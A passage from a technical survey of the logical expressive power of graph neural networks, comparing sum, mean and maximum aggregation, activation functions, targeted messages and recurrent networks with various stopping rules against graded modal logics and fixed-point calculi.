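The theorem also requires the function to be bounded and to approach its limit faster than any power of 1/x approaches zero. It therefore does not apply to arctan, which approaches its limit only about as fast as 1/x, or to smooth functions that grow without bound, such as softplus, log(1 + eˣ).

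The proof compares two trees. In both, the root has m neighbours, and all but one of these have k leaves. The remaining neighbour has no leaf in one tree and one leaf in the other, so the formula is false at the first root and true at the second. Fix k and let m grow. By induction on the layers, the root's vector approaches a limit that is the same for both trees. The neighbours' vectors also approach limits, and g(j) stands for the limit at a neighbour with j leaves. The root receives roughly

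(m − 1)·g(k) + g(0) or (m − 1)·g(k) + g(1)

If g(k) is not 0, this sum grows without bound, so the activation function flattens out and the single odd term no longer matters. If g is 0 everywhere, the odd term is 0 too. Otherwise g has only finitely many zeros, and a large enough k avoids them. The activation function approaches its limit fast enough that even m small errors add up to almost nothing.

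The two outputs therefore come arbitrarily close, so no fixed gap can separate them. A threshold without a gap could still separate them, and Schönherr and Lutz list sum networks with the sigmoid and a threshold among the cases that deserve study. For mean aggregation, where the aggregated value does not grow with the number of neighbors, they find that the sigmoid works as well as ReLU for the formulas such networks can express.

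For any two trees in the proof, some sigmoid network gives the roots clearly different outputs, so the failure does not come from limited separation power.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, tanh(x) rounds to exactly 1 when x is above about 9 and to exactly −1 when x is below about −9, so tanh as a computer evaluates it is a capped function.

### Networks that grow with the degree

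The failure comes from nodes with many neighbours, so Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto let the network depend on the largest number of neighbours, Δ. For every GML formula of depth d (where depth includes both connectives and quantifiers), a network with d rounds expresses the formula on graphs of any size in which no node has more than Δ neighbours. The size of the network's combination functions grows like d·log log Δ for the sigmoid and tanh, and like d·log Δ for arctan.

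These networks apply a *step-like* function several times within each round. Such a function is smooth, maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and has a slope below 1 in absolute value at both points, so repeating it pushes nearby numbers towards 0 or 1. One example is 1/2 + (2/π)·arctan(2x − 1), whose slope at 0 and 1 is about 0.64, so each repetition multiplies a small error by roughly 0.64. Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto combine several tanh or sigmoid units to get a slope of exactly 0, and each repetition then roughly squares the error. The error has to fall below about 1/Δ because a node may add up the errors from Δ neighbours.

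The size need not grow at all if the weights may. In the original construction for GML, one can replace truncated ReLU of z by sigmoid(λ·(z − 1/2)). A steepness of λ = 4·ln(4(Δ + 2)) then keeps the total error at every node below 1/4. The table gives what the proofs require, apart from a constant number of extra repetitions:

| Largest number of neighbours | Repetitions, sigmoid or tanh | Repetitions, arctan | Steepness λ of a single sigmoid |
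|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 42 | 34 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 77 | 61 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5 | 112 | 89 |

### The experiments

Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto's first experiment used pairs of trees like those in the proof. They compared a hand-built network that computes the formula exactly with arctan networks built as above, measuring the difference between the outputs at the two roots, which should be 1. For the exact network, it was always 1. For arctan networks with eight or fewer repetitions, it was not reliably close to 1 on trees of more than about 1,500 nodes. With ten repetitions, it stayed close to 1 up to 4,000 nodes, the largest size they tried.

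They report a similar result, with twelve repetitions, for the formula "x is red and has a neighbour with a red and a blue neighbour". But with the colours they describe, this formula is true at both roots when there are at least two neighbours and k is at least 1. A difference of 1 would then be an error, so this half of the experiment is hard to interpret.

In the second experiment they trained networks on the same two formulas, one with the sigmoid and one with truncated ReLU. The training set had 3,750 random graphs with 50 to 2,000 nodes and five neighbours per node on average, and the test set had 1,250 similar graphs. The errors were about equal, but slightly lower with the sigmoid.

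This shows that ReLU's guarantee brings no visible benefit when training on such graphs. It does not test the theorem, because a small sigmoid network can be correct at nodes with around five neighbours. The first formula is also easy to predict, since it would hold at about 97 per cent of the nodes if the edges were placed uniformly at random.

### Is uniformity too strict?

Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto argue that uniform expressibility is desirable but should be considered alongside other measures. Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations cannot uniformly express even a short formula, yet log log Δ grows so slowly that the two authors regard it as a constant in practice. They add that people rarely know in advance which formula a network should learn, and that suitable weights may be hard to find even when they exist.

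The positive theorem is also stronger than a typical non-uniform result, because one network works for graphs with any number of nodes, as long as their degree stays within a fixed bound. Molecules meet this condition because each atom has only a few bonds.

The case for keeping the uniform standard is strongest for graphs with hubs, such as social networks, where one account may have millions of neighbours. The designer must choose Δ before building the network, and a node that exceeds it can get a wrong answer without warning, as with the 149 neighbours above. Rosenbluth's objection to non-uniform results applies here too, with degree in place of graph size. Translating a network into logic also requires uniformity, because if a sigmoid network agrees with a GML formula only up to degree Δ, a property proved for the formula may fail for the network at a node with more than Δ neighbours.

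## Does it matter how messages are formed and combined?

The sigmoid fails at hubs because a sum over neighbours grows with their number. A mean or a maximum does not grow this way, and many systems in use take one or the other. Schönherr and Lutz mention GraphSAGE and Pinterest's recommender PinSAGE, which take means, and graph convolutional networks, which take weighted means. A random sample of neighbours is enough to estimate a mean, which helps at nodes with very many of them.

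Means and maxima lose information that a sum keeps. Xu and colleagues, one of the two groups that proved the separation theorem, compared the three in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018). If red nodes send (1, 0) and blue nodes send (0, 1), a node receives:

| Neighbours | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| one red, one blue | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
| two red, two blue | (2, 2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 1) |
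| two red, one blue | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 1) |

The sum is different in every row. The mean keeps only the proportions, and the maximum keeps only which colours occur.

For uniform expressibility, Hauke and Wałęga worked out how the classifiers of these networks compare. In the table, "any" stands for networks with arbitrary aggregation functions:

| Networks | Results |
|---|---|
| AC-GNNs | max ⊊ mean ⊊ sum ⊆ any = infinitary GML |
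| ACR-GNNs | max ⊊ mean ⊊ sum = any = infinitary C2 |
| simple AC-GNNs | max ⊊ mean, and max ⊊ sum ⊊ any = infinitary GML |
| simple ACR-GNNs | max ⊊ mean, and max ⊊ sum ⊊ any = infinitary C2 |

For AC-GNNs, they also state that sums are strictly weaker than arbitrary aggregation, but their proof has a gap, as the higher-degree example below shows. In simple networks, sums can do things that means cannot. Hauke and Wałęga leave open whether means can also do things that sums cannot.

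### Maximum and plain modal logic

AC-GNNs with maximum aggregation compute exactly the classifiers that modal logic defines. Modal logic quantifies over neighbours with ◇φ, "some neighbour satisfies φ", and □φ, "every neighbour satisfies φ", which is short for ¬◇¬φ.

We can reuse the construction for GML to turn a formula into a network. The coordinate for ◇φ becomes the maximum of the coordinate for φ over the vertex's neighbours, or 0 if the vertex has no neighbours.

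In the other direction, the maximum ignores repetitions, so the argument for bounded networks applies. Every layer produces only finitely many vectors, and for each vector, a modal formula defines the vertices that receive it.

A maximum readout adds "some node in the graph satisfies φ", which still falls short of first-order logic with two variables. On a path of three red nodes, every node has the same vector after every layer, because the maximum of equal vectors is the same vector. So no such network can express "x has an edge to every other node", which is true only at the middle node. (Hauke and Wałęga write this property as the negation of ∃y ¬E(x, y). But ∃y ¬E(x, y) is true at every node, since no node has an edge to itself, so the formula also has to require that y differs from x.)

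### Means and ratio modal logic

A mean network cannot count neighbours. In a complete graph, every two nodes share an edge. If all the nodes have the same colour, they also have the same vector, and the mean of equal vectors is that vector. So for k ≥ 2, the network gives the same answer on the complete graphs with k and k + 1 nodes of that colour, with or without a mean readout, even though each node has at least k neighbours only in the larger graph.

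Mean aggregation can express proportions, however. With one layer and a threshold, a network that uses it can test whether at least half of a node's neighbours are red. A network with maximum aggregation cannot do this because, if the neighbours have no other edges, it gives the same output for a node with two red neighbours and one white one as for a node with one red neighbour and two white ones.

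*Ratio modal logic* (RML) has quantifiers for such conditions. The formula ◇≥r φ means that at least a fraction r of the neighbours satisfy φ, and ◇>r φ means that more than a fraction r do. At a node without neighbours, ◇≥r φ is true and ◇>r φ is false. The modal quantifier ◇φ is the special case ◇>0 φ. Local MP2 can also express these quantifiers when r is rational. For example, "at least half of the neighbours are red" is 2 · #y[E(x, y) ∧ Red(y)] − #y[E(x, y)] ≥ 0.

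Schönherr and Lutz prove that mean networks match RML exactly in the non-uniform setting. Their construction uses the gaps between the fractions of neighbours that can occur. On graphs with ten nodes, the smallest possible fraction above 1/2 is 5/9, so if f is truncated ReLU, f(18 · mean − 9) is 1 when more than half of the neighbours are red and 0 otherwise. On graphs with 100 nodes, the smallest such fraction is 50/99, so the weight has to rise from 18 to 198.

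In this setting, RML is stronger than modal logic and weaker than GML, since a GML formula can list all the exact counts that give a ratio when the graph size is fixed. Over all graphs, neither RML nor GML contains the other, because GML cannot express "at least half" and RML cannot express "at least two".

### Computing a maximum with means

Hauke and Wałęga's proof that means can replace maxima uses the fact that a maximum network produces only finitely many values. Suppose that these are −7, 0, 3.39 and 5.5. The *thermometer code* of a value has a 1 for each value on the list up to and including it:

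| Value | Code |
|---|---|
| −7 | 1000 |
| 0 | 1100 |
| 3.39 | 1110 |
| 5.5 | 1111 |

If a node's neighbours have the values −7, 3.39 and 3.39, the mean of their codes is (1, 2/3, 2/3, 0). Replacing every positive entry by 1 gives 1110, the code of the maximum, 3.39. In general, an entry of the mean is positive exactly when at least one neighbour's code has a 1 in that position.

Replacing positive entries by 1 while keeping 0 at 0 requires a discontinuous function, because a positive entry can be arbitrarily close to 0 when there are many neighbours. For example, if one neighbour in a million has the value 5.5, the last entry of the mean is 0.000001, and it still has to become 1. For simple networks, Hauke and Wałęga therefore allow the step function as an activation function in this proof. They leave open whether ReLU alone is enough.

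### Two opposite rankings

Schönherr and Lutz seem to contradict this result. They find mean networks strictly *weaker* than maximum networks, relative to monadic second-order logic (MSO). The difference comes from two assumptions, that the combination functions are continuous and that the final decision compares one number with a threshold:

| Combination functions | Final decision | MSO classifiers of mean networks |
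|---|---|---|
| continuous | threshold | alternation-free modal logic |
| continuous | any function | modal logic |
| any function | threshold | modal logic |

In *alternation-free* modal logic, a formula cannot contain both ◇ and □ once every negation is moved directly in front of a colour. For example, it excludes "some neighbour is red and no neighbour is blue", or ◇Red ∧ □¬Blue.

The following argument shows why a mean network with continuous combination functions and a threshold cannot express this formula. Take n white nodes on the left and n nodes on the right, with an edge from each left node to each right node. A share r of the right nodes is red, a share b is blue, and the rest are white. All left nodes have the same vector, and so do all right nodes of the same colour. A left node's mean over its neighbours is therefore the average of the red, blue and white vectors with weights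 r, b and 1 − r − b. By induction on the layers, all vectors are continuous functions of r and b and do not depend on n. Let F(r, b) be the number that the network compares with its threshold t at the left nodes. The formula is true at these nodes exactly when r > 0 and b = 0.

- If the network accepts when F ≥ t, then F(1/n, 0) ≥ t for every n. By continuity F(0, 0) ≥ t, so the network also accepts when there are no red nodes.
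- If it accepts when F > t, then F(1/2, 1/n) ≤ t for every even n, because it has to reject when there are blue nodes. By continuity F(1/2, 0) ≤ t, so it also rejects when half of the right nodes are red and none are blue.

The argument also covers mean readouts, since the average over the whole graph depends only on r and b as well. ReLU is continuous, so this answers the question that Hauke and Wałęga left open. ReLU alone is not enough, because a maximum network with ReLU does express the formula. (They accept a node if every entry of its last vector reaches the threshold, but this is the same as comparing the smallest entry, which is a continuous function of the vector.)

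Mean and maximum networks with ReLU are incomparable in expressive power, because mean networks can express "at least half", which is not definable in MSO, and maximum networks can mix ◇ and □, which mean networks cannot. If combination functions may be discontinuous, mean networks can express all of RML, and the ranking of Hauke and Wałęga holds.

### The average ratio among neighbours

With arbitrary combination functions, sums can replace means. Each node sends an additional 1, and the receiver divides the sum of the messages by the sum of these 1s. Simple networks cannot divide. Hauke and Wałęga conjecture that simple ACR-GNNs with sums cannot test whether the share of red nodes among a neighbour's own neighbours, averaged over all neighbours of v, is greater than 1/2. Two layers of means compute this average.

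A sum network can easily compare the pooled counts, but these can give a different answer from the average share. If v has three neighbours and the red shares around them are 1/5, 2/3 and 3/4, then exactly half of the 12 pooled nodes are red, while the average share is about 0.54.

Hauke and Wałęga give no proof, but a degree argument similar to Khalife's for polynomial activation functions settles the conjecture for ReLU:

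1. Let v be a white node with m white neighbours, and let the i-th neighbour have pᵢ red and qᵢ white leaves. A simple network with L layers compares finitely many polynomials in these counts with 0, and the results determine its answer at v. The polynomials have degree at most L, however large m is, even with a readout.
2. For large counts, the property changes from false to true where the sum of the fractions pᵢ/(pᵢ + qᵢ) passes m/2. Multiplying out the denominators turns this boundary into the zero set of a polynomial of degree m that does not factor. Any other non-zero polynomial that is 0 on a whole piece of the boundary must be a multiple of it, so its degree is at least m.
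3. Choose m larger than L. Some point of the boundary then avoids the zeros of all the network's polynomials, or more precisely of their highest-degree parts. Multiplying the counts at this point by a large number leads to trees on both sides of the boundary for which all the network's comparisons have the same results. The network gives these trees the same answer, although only some of them have the property.

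In simple networks with ReLU, then, neither means nor sums can replace the other.

### When sums can and cannot approximate

The sum network in this argument fails only close to the boundary. In *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum*, Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023) study networks that output numbers. They prove that sum networks can approximate every mean or maximum network if the initial values at the nodes are bounded. This means that for every error ε > 0, some sum network stays within ε of the given network's output on all graphs.

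The idea for the mean is to build a staircase. Suppose that d neighbours have values between 0 and 1 with the sum S. For steps of width a, a slightly simplified version of the construction computes

a · ( f(S/a) + f((S − a·d)/a) + f((S − 2a·d)/a) + … )

with one term for each step from 0 to 1 − a. A term is 0 if the mean is below its step, and 1 once the mean is clearly above it. Four neighbours with the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 have S = 2.4. With a = 1/4, the terms are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the result is 0.75, while the true mean is 0.6. The error is never more than a, whatever the number of neighbours. But the size of the network grows in proportion to 1/a, and over several layers the bound on its size grows exponentially with the depth.

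If the initial values can be arbitrarily large, ReLU networks with sums cannot approximate the mean or the maximum. In a star whose centre has k leaves with the value c, the mean and the maximum over the leaves are both c. The network's output at the centre always equals one of finitely many polynomials in k and c, in which c occurs only in products with k. For fixed c and growing k, the output therefore tends to infinity or stays at a constant that does not depend on c. There are only finitely many such constants, so a large enough c is far from all of them.

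Sums can also fail when all nodes start with the same value, if the target function combines sums with means. Suppose a node u has k neighbours, each also connected to the same c outer nodes. One sum layer gives each neighbour of u its degree, c + 1. Taking the mean over these neighbours and subtracting 1 gives c, which no sum network can approximate. On large stars with k leaves, even a network that uses sums, means and maxima together computes a polynomial in k, so it cannot approximate the square root of k.

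Rosenbluth and colleagues trained two-layer networks on both tasks, using the 10,000 graphs with k and c up to 100, and tested them with k and c up to 1,000. They measured the relative error, which is 1 for a network that always outputs 0. On the stars, the mean network's error was below 0.0001 throughout. The sum network's error was about 1 for k = 500 and c up to 100, and it grew with both k and c. On the graphs without initial values, the sum network did about as badly. The network with both sums and means had an error of around 0.1, so training came near the exact solution but did not reach it.

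These graphs were chosen to be hard for sums, and results differ on real benchmarks. *When Design Rules Break* (2026) compares versions of GIN with sums, means and maxima. On a group of datasets where neighbours' labels reveal a lot about a node's own label, average accuracy was 0.796 for sums, 0.783 for maxima and 0.534 for means. The theory does not predict that maxima would do almost as well as sums, and exact counts apparently matter little on most of these datasets. One exception is Amazon-Computers, a network of products that customers buy together, where sums reached 0.829 and means and maxima both reached 0.373.

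### Messages that depend on the receiver

In all the networks so far, each node sends the same message to all its neighbours. In a *two-sided* network, the message from w to v depends on the vectors of both nodes. In *Are Targeted Messages More Effective?*, Grohe and Rosenbluth (2024) report that practitioners tend to consider two-sided networks superior, and ask whether these networks can compute more.

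In the non-uniform setting, they cannot. Nodes with the same colour still receive the same messages, so colour refinement limits both kinds of network, and one-sided networks already reach this limit on graphs of any given size. Grohe and Rosenbluth prove that this equality also holds for families of polynomial size and bounded depth. Their proof goes through logic. Two-sided families correspond to GFO+C with built-in relations, and one-sided families to its *modal* fragment, in which a formula about a neighbour y may not mention x. The formula

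∃k ( k = #y E(x, y) ∧ ∃y ( E(x, y) ∧ k < #x E(y, x) ) )

shows how the modal fragment gets around this restriction. It means "x has a neighbour of higher degree", and the number variable k carries the degree of x past the quantifier. Grohe and Rosenbluth show that the two logics are equally expressive on undirected graphs, even for properties that compare whole sets of degrees.

A single network has no number variables, and in this setting one-sided and two-sided networks differ. A two-sided network with sum aggregation needs two layers to check whether a node v has a neighbour of higher degree. In the first layer, every node computes its degree. In the second, each neighbour w sends v the message f(degree of w − degree of v), which is 1 if w has the higher degree and 0 otherwise.

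No one-sided ReLU network with sums can express this property. For the proof, take m nodes on the left and n on the right, with an edge between every left and every right node. A left node has degree n and its neighbours have degree m, so the property holds on the left exactly when m > n. In each layer, left nodes add up n equal vectors and right nodes add up m equal vectors. The entries on the left can therefore combine only the terms

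1, n, mn, mn², m²n², …

and the entries on the right only 1, m, mn, m²n and so on. Each list has one term of each degree, so a left node can never form m − n. If m is n − 1 or n + 1 and n is large, the term of highest degree determines the sign of the whole expression, and the sign is the same in both cases. ReLU then either keeps both expressions or replaces both by 0. By induction, the network's answer on the left is the same for m = n − 1 and m = n + 1, although the property holds only for m = n + 1.

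Grohe and Rosenbluth's theorem covers all activation functions that *preserve fast convergence*, including ReLU and the logistic sigmoid. For m = n ± 1, the entries need not equal such a polynomial, but the difference has to shrink faster than any power of 1/n. The theorem also assumes that the network aggregates only by sums over neighbours. With a readout, a left node could receive the total m + n and compute m − n. Rosenbluth notes in his thesis that one-sided networks with both sums and means can express the property. He leaves open whether two-sided networks can do anything that one-sided networks with sums, means and maxima cannot.

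For networks that use only means or only maxima, targeted messages add nothing even in the uniform setting. A maximum network has finitely many possible vectors, so each node can send a code with a separate entry for each possible vector. The maximum of these codes shows which vectors occur among the receiver's neighbours, and the receiver can then compute the messages those neighbours would have sent. A similar argument works for means, using finitely many values as approximations.

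### What the impossibility rests on

The square root does not preserve fast convergence. A left node can use it to compute √(mn) − n, which is positive exactly when m > n. On arbitrary graphs, factorials are enough to test whether a node v has a neighbour of higher degree. If v has d neighbours, let each neighbour send the factorial of its own degree, and let v accept if the sum is greater than d · d!. If no neighbour has a degree above d, the sum is at most d · d!. If one does, that neighbour alone sends at least (d + 1)!, which is greater. For d = 3, the limit is 18. Neighbours of degrees 3, 3 and 3 send exactly 18 in total, while neighbours of degrees 1, 1 and 4 send 26.

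A one-sided AC-GNN with sums can express the higher-degree property if its combination functions are arbitrary, and it can do so using only whole numbers. Hauke and Wałęga use this property to prove that such networks cannot express everything that infinitary GML can. Their proof relies on a theorem by Grohe and Rosenbluth that restricts the activation functions, so it holds for simple networks but not for arbitrary combination functions.

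If vectors may contain real numbers, the claim is false for arbitrary combination functions. A node with the k-th colour can send the logarithm of the k-th prime. If a node receives the sum log 60, then it has two neighbours of the first colour and one each of the second and third, because 60 = 2 · 2 · 3 · 5. Prime factorisation is unique, so every multiset of colours has its own sum, and sums are as powerful as arbitrary aggregation. No such code exists with rational numbers, because any D + 1 rational vectors with D entries satisfy a nontrivial linear equation with integer coefficients, so some two different multisets have the same sum. Settling whether sums are weaker than infinitary GML in that case needs a different proof.

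## What changes when the number of rounds is not fixed?

An AC-GNN cannot express "some path leads from v to a red node", because its number of layers is fixed. A *recurrent* GNN avoids this limit by repeating one layer, with the same weights, for as many rounds as the graph requires. The repeated part may also be a block of several layers, as in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits* (2026). The earliest GNNs were already recurrent, and repeated a layer until the vectors hardly changed.

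Ahvonen and colleagues give a recurrent network for reachability with a single number per node. Red nodes start with 1 and all others with 0. In each round, a node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own and applies truncated ReLU, so it switches to 1 as soon as a neighbour has 1, and then stays there. The example graph is a path p–q–r–s–t in which only t is red, together with a separate edge y–z between two white nodes:

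| Round | p | q | r | s | t | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The values are correct from round 4 on. Up to round 3, however, p has the same value as y, although p can reach a red node and y cannot. The network therefore needs a rule for when to read off the answer.

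### When does the network stop?

Different papers use different rules. Pflueger, Tena Cucala and Kostylev (2024), in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Their Connections to Bisimulation and Logic*, studied two of them, and Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues (2025), in *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus*, introduced another:

| Rule | Answer at v | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| accepting vectors | "yes" if v's vector is in a fixed set in at least one round | Ahvonen and colleagues |
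| settled answers | the output at v once it stops changing, or "no" if it never does | Pflueger and colleagues |
| graph size | the output after g(n) rounds, for n nodes and a fixed function g | Pflueger and colleagues |
| common halt | the output in the first round in which a halting function is true at every node | Bollen and colleagues |
| own halt | the output when v's "finished" entry becomes 1, with n as part of the input | Rosenbluth and Grohe |

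All five rules work for reachability. With the common halt, for example, each node can store its previous value, and the halting function can test whether the previous and current values are equal. On the example graph, they are first equal at every node in round 5. A node could not safely use this test to halt on its own, because p's value stays the same in rounds 1 to 3 but changes in round 4.

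The rules differ on the opposite property, "no path leads from v to a red node". Under the rule of settled answers, the network only has to swap "yes" and "no". With accepting vectors, no network expresses the property, whatever its functions are. Suppose a network accepts the nodes of a white cycle after t rounds. On a much longer cycle with one red node, a node more than t steps from the red one has the same vectors up to round t as the nodes of the white cycle, so the network wrongly accepts it too.

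### Real numbers and infinitely long formulas

Ahvonen and colleagues prove that recurrent networks with accepting vectors, real numbers and arbitrary functions AGG and COM match the logic *ω-GML*. A formula of ω-GML is either a GML formula or a disjunction of countably many GML formulas. Reachability is

Red ∨ ◇Red ∨ ◇◇Red ∨ ◇◇◇Red ∨ …

The disjuncts in ω-GML may be nested to any depth, whereas the infinitary GML that matches AC-GNNs limits the depth. If the depth in ω-GML is limited, the resulting logic matches networks with a fixed number of rounds.

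Both directions of the proof use the colours of colour refinement. A GML formula defines each colour after t rounds, and there are only countably many colours. A network translates into the disjunction of the formulas for all colours with which it accepts a node in the corresponding round. Conversely, a disjunction of GML formulas translates into a network that computes each node's colour round by round and accepts the colours that make one of the disjuncts true.

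Like its fixed-depth counterpart, ω-GML can define undecidable properties, so the theorem gives only an upper bound for usable networks.

### Floating-point numbers and programs

For floating-point networks, Ahvonen and colleagues obtain a logic with finite formulas, the *graded modal substitution calculus* (GMSC). A GMSC program has finitely many variables, each with two rules. The first is a GML formula that gives the variable's initial truth value at each node. The second is a GML formula that may also contain the program's variables, and it gives the variable's value in each later round from the values in the previous round. The program accepts a node if a designated variable is true there in some round.

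The program for reachability is

X(0) := Red  and  X := ◇X

After i rounds, X is true at the nodes from which some walk of exactly i steps ends at a red node.

A second program concerns directed graphs, where ◇ and □ refer to the nodes that x points to:

X(0) := □⊥  and  X := ◇X ∧ □X

Here ⊥ is always false, so □⊥ is true at the nodes without outgoing edges. Take a graph with the edges v → a → b and v → c → d. X is true at b and d in round 0, at a and c in round 1, and at v in round 2. If we delete d, X is true at c only in round 0 and at a only in round 1. It is never true at both in the same round, so the program does not accept v. In general, the program accepts the nodes from which all walks reach a dead end after the same number of steps.

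The match assumes that the networks are bounded, which holds when they add floating-point numbers in increasing order. A network then has finitely many possible vectors and can distinguish only finitely many multisets of neighbours' vectors. A program can use one variable for each vector, with a rule that lists the combinations that produce it.

For the converse, a network evaluates the program's rules one level of nesting per round, as in the construction for GML. Other entries in its vectors serve as a clock, so that the network can accept only in rounds when the truth values are complete. This construction needs only sums and truncated ReLU. The equivalence holds for every classifier that either side can define, without restriction to a background logic. It also extends to other stopping rules if the program's acceptance rule changes in the same way.

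On a finite graph, the values in a program's run eventually repeat, so an algorithm can always determine whether the program accepts. GMSC is therefore strictly weaker than ω-GML. The difference disappears for properties definable in monadic second-order logic (MSO). *If MSO defines a property, then a recurrent network with real numbers computes it if and only if one with floating-point numbers does.*

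The proof uses the theorem that every MSO formula about trees has an equivalent automaton with finitely many states. If a network accepts v in round k, the first k levels of v's unravelling determine the answer. A GMSC program can detect this as follows. For each tree that agrees with the levels seen so far, there is a set of states from which the automaton accepts that tree. Each node stores the collection of these sets, and only finitely many collections are possible. The program accepts v when every set in v's collection contains the automaton's initial state, because then nothing further down the tree can change the result.

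Floating-point networks also compute some properties outside MSO. The example with walks of equal length is one.

### Fixed points

GMSC cannot express "no path leads to a red node". The *graded modal μ-calculus* (μGML) can. It adds two operators to GML. The formula μX.φ(X) defines a set of nodes by starting with the empty set and applying φ until nothing changes, and νX.φ(X) does the same starting with all nodes. Since X may not occur under a negation, the set can only grow in the first case and only shrink in the second. Two examples are

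μX.( Red ∨ ◇X )  and  νX.( ¬Red ∧ □X )

The first defines reachability and the second its negation. Operators can also be nested. On directed graphs,

νY.μX.( (Red ∧ ◇Y) ∨ ◇X )

means that some endless walk from x visits red nodes infinitely often. Neither μGML nor GMSC contains the other, because μGML translates into MSO and so cannot express the property about walks of equal length.

Pflueger and colleagues compare recurrent networks with μGML under the rule of settled answers, and allow the networks to use arbitrary functions. These networks can compute every classifier that gives graded bisimilar nodes the same answer, including undecidable ones. To show this, one can fix a list of all finite pointed graphs. In each round, a node finds the first graph on the list that fits its current colour and outputs the classifier's answer for that graph. The node's choice changes only finitely often,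 because the true graph is on the list. The final choice is graded bisimilar to the true graph, so the final answer is correct.

The main theorem is again relative to a background logic, here first-order logic extended with a restricted form of least fixed points. Among the properties this logic defines, the networks compute exactly those definable in μGML. The theorem uses a version of μGML that can follow edges in both directions because the networks can.

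Bollen and colleagues show that much simpler networks suffice for μGML. For every μGML formula, they construct a recurrent network with sums and ReLU that halts on every finite graph with the correct answer at every node, after a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the graph.

Iterating every fixed point n + 1 times would be enough, but the network has no access to the number of nodes n, so it tries k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each k, it iterates every fixed point k times, restarting the inner ones whenever an outer one advances, and checks whether the last iterations changed anything at any node. If they changed nothing, the result is correct and the network halts. For reachability on a star with a red centre and 1,000 leaves, it halts at k = 3.

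One obstacle is that the network has to reset its counters to 0 between attempts. A ReLU layer cannot reset arbitrarily large counters in a single round, but it can lower a counter by 1 per round until it reaches 0.

Bollen and colleagues also state that every halting network gives graded bisimilar nodes the same answer. This is true on connected undirected graphs, since a graded bisimulation then relates every node of one graph to some node of the other. It can fail on graphs with several components, because the halting round depends on all of them. For example, a network can have a halting function that is true at isolated nodes from round 1 on and at all other nodes from round 2 on, and answer "yes" only if it halts in round 1. This network accepts an isolated node in a graph without edges, but rejects the same node if there is an edge elsewhere in the graph. No μGML formula can distinguish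 these two cases. The networks built from formulas are unaffected.

Bollen and Vansummeren's *On Halting vs Converging in Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* therefore considers only halting networks that respect graded bisimulation. On undirected graphs, these express the same classifiers as *converging* networks, in which every node's vector must settle. Together with the earlier results, this implies that, among the properties definable in MSO, converging networks express exactly those that μGML can define, and that sums and ReLU are enough to do so. Networks in which only the answers have to settle express at least as much.

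The step from networks to formulas is less firmly established. Bollen and colleagues wrote only that a recent result on μGML over finite graphs "suggests" it, and Bonet (2026), in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation*, describes it as known only conditionally.

Bonet proves an unconditional equivalence for a smaller class of networks, which aggregate by a function such as the maximum. Each node's vector must converge to one of finitely many final values, and further conditions ensure that a node's colour and its neighbours' final vectors determine its own final vector. For some networks, these conditions can be verified from the weights, whereas the rules of accepting vectors and settled answers refer to infinitely many rounds. The class computes exactly the Boolean combinations of reachability properties and *safety* properties. A safety property requires every node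 that v can reach to satisfy some condition.

It cannot compute "v can reach a node from which some endless walk visits only red nodes", or even "an endless walk starts at v". Bonet's explanation for nested properties is that computing the outer fixed point requires evidence that the inner one has settled. Either a common halting function or counters that grow with the graph can provide this evidence.

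### All computable functions

Rosenbluth and Grohe study recurrent networks that use sums, ReLU and rational weights. Each node's initial vector also contains the size of the graph. They prove that these networks compute exactly the computable functions that respect colour refinement. A function respects colour refinement if it gives the same value to any two nodes that have the same colour in every round and are in graphs of equal size.

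The construction works as follows:

1. Each node collects its colour after 2n rounds. Written out in full, the colour can be exponentially long, but storing repeated parts only once keeps it polynomial.
2. From this colour, the node reconstructs some graph that contains a node of the same colour, and runs the required algorithm on it. The result is correct because the function respects colour refinement.
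3. The messages leave enough spare digits for sums not to overflow, and each node recovers the multiset of its neighbours' messages.
4. A ReLU network simulates the whole calculation as a Turing machine, one step per round. Nodes may need different numbers of steps, so a separate part of the network synchronises them.

Repetition thus makes up for weak arithmetic as well as for limited depth. For example, a node can compute the parity of its number of neighbours. It stores this number as d, along with a second entry b, which starts at 0. In each round in which d is positive, it lowers d by 1 and replaces b by 1 − b. If d starts at 5, the pairs (d, b) are (5, 0), (4, 1), (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the final 1 means "odd". ReLU can carry out each step exactly. The star argument against parity does not apply, because the number of rounds now grows with the number of neighbours. But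 the network needs exact arithmetic. The floating-point networks of Ahvonen and colleagues cannot compute parity, since they count only up to a constant.

The extra time is polynomial, but Rosenbluth and Grohe's upper bound on it grows like n¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ for a graph of 100 nodes. They leave open whether a faster construction exists.

They also prove that the networks need the graph size as an input to reach their full power, unless a global readout lets them compute it. Networks with a global readout can compute exactly the computable functions that respect 1-WL.

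However many rounds it runs, a recurrent network cannot separate nodes that colour refinement does not separate, so it still cannot express "x lies on a triangle" under any of the five stopping rules. Knowing the graph size does not help, because the ring and the pair of triangles from the earlier example both have six nodes. On connected graphs, Rosenbluth and Grohe remove this limit by giving each node a random initial number. The network can then compute any computable function of a graph and a node, and repeated runs can make the probability of error arbitrarily small.

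## What is known for architectures that see more than neighbours?

Passing messages along edges cannot detect triangles, so researchers have designed architectures in which a node receives more than its neighbours' vectors. Some detect small patterns around each node, mark one node at a time, or give the nodes identifiers. Others compute a vector for every pair or triple of nodes, or let every node attend to the whole graph.

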